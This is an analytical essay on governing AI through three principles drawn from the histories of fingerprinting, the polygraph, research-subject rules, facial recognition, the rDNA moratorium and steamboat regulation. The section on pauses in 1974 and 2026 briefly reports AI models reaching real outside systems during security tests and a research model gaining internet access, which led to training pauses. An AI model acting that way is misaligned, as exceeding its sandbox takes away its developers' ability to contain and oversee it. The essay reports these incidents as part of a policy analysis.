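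The FBI investigated the mistake, and national panels of scientists reexamined the evidence for fingerprint matching in 2009 and 2016. Examiners got new procedures and training as a result. The 2016 panel, which advised the president, also estimated from an FBI study that false matches might occur as often as once in 306 comparisons. American courts had started accepting fingerprints about a century earlier, long before anyone had properly measured the technique's errors, so the contrast with the polygraph favors fingerprinting less than Aidinoff and Kaiser suggest.

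Still, use in court probably made mistakes easier to find and correct. A defendant has a lawyer who can challenge the match, and a wrongful arrest for terrorism makes the news. Someone who fails a polygraph at a job interview doesn't get the job, and nobody investigates whether the test was wrong.

### Research subjects and their data

The rules on medical research also followed a scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a commission to recommend protections for research subjects and required an institutional review board (IRB) to approve federally funded research on people. An IRB is a local committee that must include at least one member who represents nonscientific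 concerns.

In the Belmont Report of 1979, the commission wrote that researchers should obtain informed consent, weigh the risks to participants against the benefits, and choose participants fairly. Federal agencies later put these principles into a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule, which they last overhauled in 2017.

Aidinoff and Kaiser compare institutional review boards (IRBs) to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and point out that neither halted research. The comparison is loose, because the Cambridge board had no biological researchers, while an IRB can meet the law's minimum with one nonscientist on a committee of the institution's own researchers.

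Aidinoff and Kaiser's criticism of the rules is stronger. Whether the Common Rule applies depends largely on who pays for the research and how researchers obtain their data. It mostly doesn't cover companies that take no federal money, and a scientist who buys a dataset from a vendor may never deal with the people in it. Few of those people agreed to let anyone train AI on their faces or medical records. Even when names are removed, analysts can often identify people by combining datasets.

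A 2018 study shows how little an IRB can do about this kind of harm. Two researchers claimed that software could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Aidinoff and Kaiser say this claim goes far beyond what is technically feasible, and they cite an article titled "The Study Has Been Approved by the IRB." The people most at risk were those outside the study whose photographs a government or an employer might later run through similar software. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying research among its risks, so the board had no duty to protect these people.

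Some privacy laws apply regardless of who funds the work. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their facial geometry. That law does not apply to government agencies, including the police.

### What the 2019 facial recognition study measured

A facial recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the pair counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Systems either compare one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, or search for one face among many, as police do with mugshots.

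In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

Aidinoff and Kaiser write in the essay that "almost all" of these algorithms showed enormous demographic disparities. Grother and colleagues, in the NIST report, found large gaps in false positives across "many, but not all" of them. Aidinoff and Kaiser also write that false positives were a hundred times more common for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe (more than a hundred, in the chapter), but they attach the number to the wrong group. In the report, the usual gap for West Africans is between 10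 and 100 times. The figure above 100 compares West African women with white men, for a group of algorithms that did especially badly on those women. For one of the more accurate algorithms, the false positive rates in the report work out at about 18 times higher for Ghanaian men than for Polish men, and about 200 times higher for Somali men.

These figures are also for one-to-one comparisons of good-quality immigration portraits, which is not how the police usually work. In searches of many faces, some developers' algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. One of them, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate NIST had tested. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, reports that others did worse for African American women in a search of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. If anything, this strengthens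 the case for regulation, because police departments could have bought better software and in most places no law required them to.

Better software would not fix everything. In an investigation, the police often set the threshold to zero, so the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the culprit is not in the database. Grother and colleagues note that the algorithm's false positive gap is then "immaterial," and that the result depends on the person who reviews the list. The FBI's examiners had a similar list when they picked out Mayfield.

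NIST still tests for these gaps, and they remain wide in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes one algorithm whose false positive rate for any group is at most three times its rate for Eastern European women, and another whose rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for European women. Part of such a gap can come from the test database, which contains more East Asian women than any other group. Better cameras would not close the gap, because false positives occur mostly when two faces really are alike, even in excellent photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

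### Wrongful arrests and the rules for police

Facial recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

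In Gatlin's and Woodruff's cases, officers could have avoided the arrest by checking the other evidence. Nine is also small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York City's police made with the help of facial recognition in their first five years of using it. But it is a minimum, because defendants do not always learn that the police used the software.

Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the systems American police buy are "not subject to regulation, standardization, or oversight." This was already wrong in 2024. San Francisco barred its agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that generally requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance and requires vendors to allow independent testing of their systems. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits police searches to certain crimes and bars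 officers from using a match alone to justify an arrest. Detroit's police accepted a similar limit in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest the chapter cites. By the end of that year, about 15 states had some limit on police use of facial recognition, although Congress had not passed a general limit.

Private users have faced penalties too. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and false matches led its staff to confront innocent customers and to search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

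The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The Act also bans building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. No federal law in the United States banned this practice when Aidinoff and Kaiser wrote.

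Some of these rules are weaker than they look. Since 2022, Virginia has required police software to score at least 98 percent for true positives in a NIST test. That score measures how often the software finds the right person when he is in the database, not how often it picks out an innocent one, which is the error behind a wrongful arrest. The law also requires minimal variation between demographic groups.

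City and state rules also apply only within their own jurisdictions. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans on facial recognition, had asked other police departments to run searches for them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a federal agency that local bans do not bind, now uses facial recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. A false match could lead the agency to detain or even deport an American citizen.

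## Do the three principles hold for AI today?

Aidinoff and Kaiser offer their three principles for technologies that spread beyond the reach of existing rules. City bans on facial recognition, for example, apply only within the city, and the rules on research subjects apply mainly to federally funded research. The principles hold up fairly well for AI in late 2026, but each needs tightening. Self-policing has some use but isn't enough. Outside oversight can do harm if the public can't see or challenge it, and reviews change little unless somebody has to act on them.

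### What scientists fail to foresee

Aidinoff and Kaiser distrust self-policing mainly because scientists and engineers have "never been good at anticipating the social and political lives" of their inventions, as they write in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers did not predict the Cold War secrecy system, the public debate over rDNA or the popular enthusiasm for the polygraph. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that we can't expect scientists to know what limits a technology should have.

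Szilard and Berg foresaw technical dangers early but missed how officials and neighbors would react. But Aidinoff and Kaiser don't show that anyone else predicted these reactions better, and the Cambridge board concluded that nobody properly knew the risks. If nobody can see far ahead, the obvious remedy is to keep checking, so these failures of foresight support recurring reviews at least as well as they support bringing in outsiders. A better reason for bringing in outsiders is that they bear some of the risk. Mayor Vellucci gave that reason when he opened the 1976 hearing, saying that "all of us stand to be affected by the outcome."

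Aidinoff and Kaiser are also too generous to the inventors. They write in the chapter's conclusion that scientists in all three histories were eager to put bounds around their technologies, but that doesn't fit their own account of Larson.

Aidinoff and Kaiser give scientists one special duty, to push against the idea that nobody can understand AI. They trace AI's opacity to corporate secrecy, technical complexity and processes that no one can explain. Research can help with the last two, but secrecy is harder to address because many of the people who know most about a company's models work for the company. Szilard, who had no employer in 1939, and Berg, who had a university post, were not in that position.

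In *Bringing Power In*, another chapter of the same book, Parthasarathy and Katzman write that Google tried to suppress a paper on the harms of large language models and fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI group, when they refused to go along. They also cite a finding that 58 percent of researchers in "ethical tech" get industry funding. They propose that every technology company have an equity team with long-term funding, a direct line to the chief executive and whistleblower protection. Without a safeguard like this, the duty to push against secrecy falls on people who may lose their jobs for doing it.

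### Pauses in 1974 and 2026

The rDNA moratorium is the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work. Berg later wrote, in a passage Vermeer quotes, that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" it. Berg was not a neutral witness, but the pause gave biologists time to propose safety rules and the NIH time to adopt them.

Vermeer thinks it worked because the community was fairly small, agreed that the risks were real and kept to technical questions about safety. Gene editing had fewer of these advantages. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. His work violated Chinese regulations, and other scientists had already publicly called for a moratorium. Some researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. A court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison, but only after the children were born.

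AI developers had even less agreement to build on. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and a number of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Jamieson and McNutt write in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* that the call "went unheeded," and Vermeer writes that many of the signatories ignored it themselves. But the signatories had asked for more than self-policing. They wanted independent experts to audit shared safety protocols, and wrote that decisions about developing AI should not rest with "unelected tech leaders."

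Vermeer suggested in 2024 that a pause might fare better if an incident made the public starkly aware of the danger. Events in 2026 partly tested this. That summer, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that some of their models had reached real outside systems during security tests. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

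The pauses seem to have been worthwhile, since OpenAI changed its procedures before resuming. But the company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again, and its competitors had no obligation to pause. Berg's moratorium, by contrast, covered a whole field and led to federal guidelines rather than one company's rules.

The testing incidents also show a gap in the first principle. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that voluntary limits fall short "especially once" a technology has moved beyond controlled laboratory settings. That describes the polygraph well, but the 2026 incidents began in the companies' own tests, before any customer was involved. They are closer to what Cambridge residents feared in 1976, that a hazard would escape the laboratory meant to contain it. The city responded with regular laboratory inspections, which are a better precedent here than the history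 of forensic technology.

A different choice of cases would also have made self-policing look better. Vermeer includes the Internet, which Aidinoff and Kaiser leave out. Engineers settled many of its technical standards by circulating open proposals called Requests for Comments. The US government paid for much of the early work, then deliberately handed control to private organizations. Vermeer thinks this might be a best case for governance led by the private sector. The engineers' main standards body later turned down a government request for protocol changes that would have made lawful surveillance easier.

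Still, the Internet's designers saw no obvious threat to human life at the start, and they worked in the open. Companies that build the most advanced AI models warn of serious dangers and keep much of their work secret. So while the Internet's history justifies saying "rarely" rather than "never," it gives little reason to let these companies govern themselves.

### Outside oversight can be bad oversight

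The second principle is that oversight must extend beyond the research community. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that long debate between researchers and nonspecialists can build trust and produce clear rules, which let research spread through universities and companies.

General Groves would have satisfied a literal reading of this principle, and so would the FBI agents who investigated physicists after the war. Aidinoff and Kaiser clearly don't want more of that, and both versions of their argument open with a call for "democratic" oversight. The principle should include that word and explain it, because an elected Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The secrecy system failed as democratic oversight because outsiders, unlike Cambridge residents later, could not see the evidence or contest the decisions.

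Vermeer judges the nuclear record more favorably. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments achieved this with little participation by private parties, let alone ordinary citizens. Deterrence and luck may partly explain this, but the record makes it hard to argue that only democratic oversight can prevent a disaster.

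Aidinoff and Kaiser criticize the classification of knowledge, while Vermeer credits controls on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. For AI, this suggests focusing more on monitoring the large computing facilities where companies train models than on trying to keep the ideas secret.

The history of encryption shows the risks of secrecy more clearly than that of nuclear weapons does. For about two decades, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, while American companies lost sales. The rules also encouraged products with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. In 1979 the National Security Agency had won some cooperation by discussing its concerns with academics, but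 that cooperation broke down as companies came to feel excluded. Aidinoff and Kaiser could have used this case, since a trained AI model is about as hard to keep within a country's borders as encryption software.

### Could a city board oversee AI?

A city can regulate a local laboratory, but it has little control over a model that a company trains in another state and offers online to most of the world. If the city refuses a permit for a data center, the company can build elsewhere, and the city's residents will use the model anyway.

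Local bodies have much more control over how their own governments use AI. Parthasarathy and Katzman report that a community group challenged Detroit's spending on acoustic gun detection using an analysis from the University of Michigan. In New York, the state's technology office studied facial recognition in schools and concluded that it would violate students' civil rights even if it became more accurate, and the state then banned its use there. Officials in Brussels or Washington would not have been better placed to decide what Detroit should buy. But somebody also has to oversee how the models are trained, and a national or international body makes more sense for that.

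Parthasarathy and Katzman's chapter raises a harder problem for the second principle, though it was not written as a reply to Aidinoff and Kaiser. They argue that participation will accomplish little while a few companies hold most of the money and decide what to build. Researchers sometimes ask marginalized groups for advice without giving them real power over priorities or results, which alienates these groups further. Parthasarathy and Katzman want public deliberation to feed directly into decisions, and participants to be paid fairly and free to say no. One of their examples is a committee of people with disabilities that advised Borealis Philanthropy and the Ford Foundation. Its members spent a year setting priorities for a program on disability and technology, then chose the first grant recipients.

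The Cambridge process meets part of this standard, because the board's advice went to a council that could ban the research. But the board considered only whether and how the biologists could do work they already had in mind. Parthasarathy and Katzman also want the public to influence what researchers work on. In Pittsburgh, computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings, heard complaints about pollution from a nearby factory, and worked with residents to build a system to track it. The evidence persuaded federal environmental officials to review the factory's compliance, and its parent company announced later that year that it would close.

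*Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (Parthasarathy and Katzman, 2024) argues that merely extending regulation does not encourage developers to design AI that helps disadvantaged people. This is true, but that is a separate job from keeping a technology safe, and regulation that only does the latter is still worth having. Boiler inspections, for example, are useful even though they don't make shipping companies serve poor towns.

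Their proposal is also easier to carry out for an air-quality monitor than for a general-purpose model with users in most countries. *Considering “Community”*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that "community" is a vague term and that people who use it should specify whom they mean. In Cambridge it could mean the laboratories' neighbors, but nobody has an equally good definition for a chatbot.

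### What a review needs in order to matter

Aidinoff and Kaiser's third principle is that specialists and affected people should regularly reassess both a technology and the social practices around it. The Collingridge dilemma, which Vermeer describes, helps explain why. A new technology is easy to change, but by the time its effects are clear, changing it has become difficult. An early review will therefore miss some effects, and a later one will need more power to correct them.

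In both versions of their argument, Aidinoff and Kaiser don't name an agency to conduct the reviews, a statute to require them or an event that would trigger one. This omission matters because scientific reviews of the polygraph, which repeatedly found the evidence for it weak, helped only where a legislature, a judge or a department was willing to act on them.

American steamboats are a more encouraging case, though also a grim one. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) follows three rounds of federal legislation. In 1838 Congress required inspections but did not define what counted as safe. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and the judges struggled to find people who understood steamboats but had no financial stake in them. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least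 70 people died. Congress passed detailed standards 33 days later, including pressure tests for boilers and licenses for pilots, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people.

Congress did not create a national Steamboat Inspection Service until 1871. The service had uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers. Lindsey concludes that AI regulators also need precise standards, technical expertise and a central authority, and that they must regulate how people use a technology as well as how companies build it. The steamboat case is a useful corrective to the Cambridge story, because local inspection worked badly for boats that moved between districts, as AI systems do.

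However, Lindsey is too optimistic in writing that steamboat safety never again needed massive reform. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River and about a thousand people died, weeks after a federal inspector had passed its rotten life preservers. A central agency with good legal powers can still inspect carelessly.

Another of Lindsey's cases shows what can happen when lawmakers write strict rules early and don't revisit them. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the rules also covered the much lighter cars that came later, and the flag requirement lasted until 1896. Critics have long blamed these laws for the slow start of Britain's car industry. Lindsey doesn't try to prove them right, but the example shows that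 a review should be able to loosen rules as well as tighten them, as the NIH did with rDNA.

Rules for AI can go out of date much faster. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the price threshold. As computing got cheaper, companies could have trained ever more powerful models for less than $100 million, and the agency could not have brought those models under the bill. Lindsey cites a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

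Regular audits can also fail if the law is vague about what they involve. A 2021 New York City law requires annual independent audits of AI hiring tools for race and gender bias. Parthasarathy and Katzman point out that the law does not adequately define the audit, and that companies have a financial incentive to look for lenient auditors. A company with a biased tool may therefore still pass its audit each year.

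The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supplying what Aidinoff and Kaiser leave out. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a suspected risk, which gives it a reason to investigate. These powers are much stronger than those of any polygraph review. But the panel's members are experts, so the panel does little to include the affected people whom Aidinoff and Kaiser also want involved. The act also exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, so it may not cover incidents like those of 2026.

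### What the retreat asked of scientists

*Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, the editorial that came out of the retreat, is much milder than Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument. Blau, Cerf and colleagues address most of the editorial, also called the Sunnylands Statement, to scientists. They also want "model creators" to publish details of their training data and keep old models available so that others can repeat experiments. Parthasarathy and Kaiser both signed the statement.

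The statement does well on recurring review, since its signatories want continuous monitoring and regularly updated guidance. It is weaker on outside oversight. Blau and colleagues call for "meaningful" public participation but give the public no decisions to make. In the National Academies' news release, *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity*, Korsen (2024) writes that the proposed strategic council would provide "guidance and oversight." In the statement itself, the council would study, monitor and advise, but nothing suggests that it could penalize anyone.

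Kaiser can hold both positions without contradiction, because the statement is about using AI in scientific research, where self-policing has more force than usual. Jamieson and McNutt describe how journals have made authors deposit their data and disclose conflicts of interest before publication, and the NIH requires its grantees to take training in responsible research. A scientist who refuses can lose a publication or a grant. A company that sells AI to police departments or employers may need neither, so it could ignore the statement without penalty.
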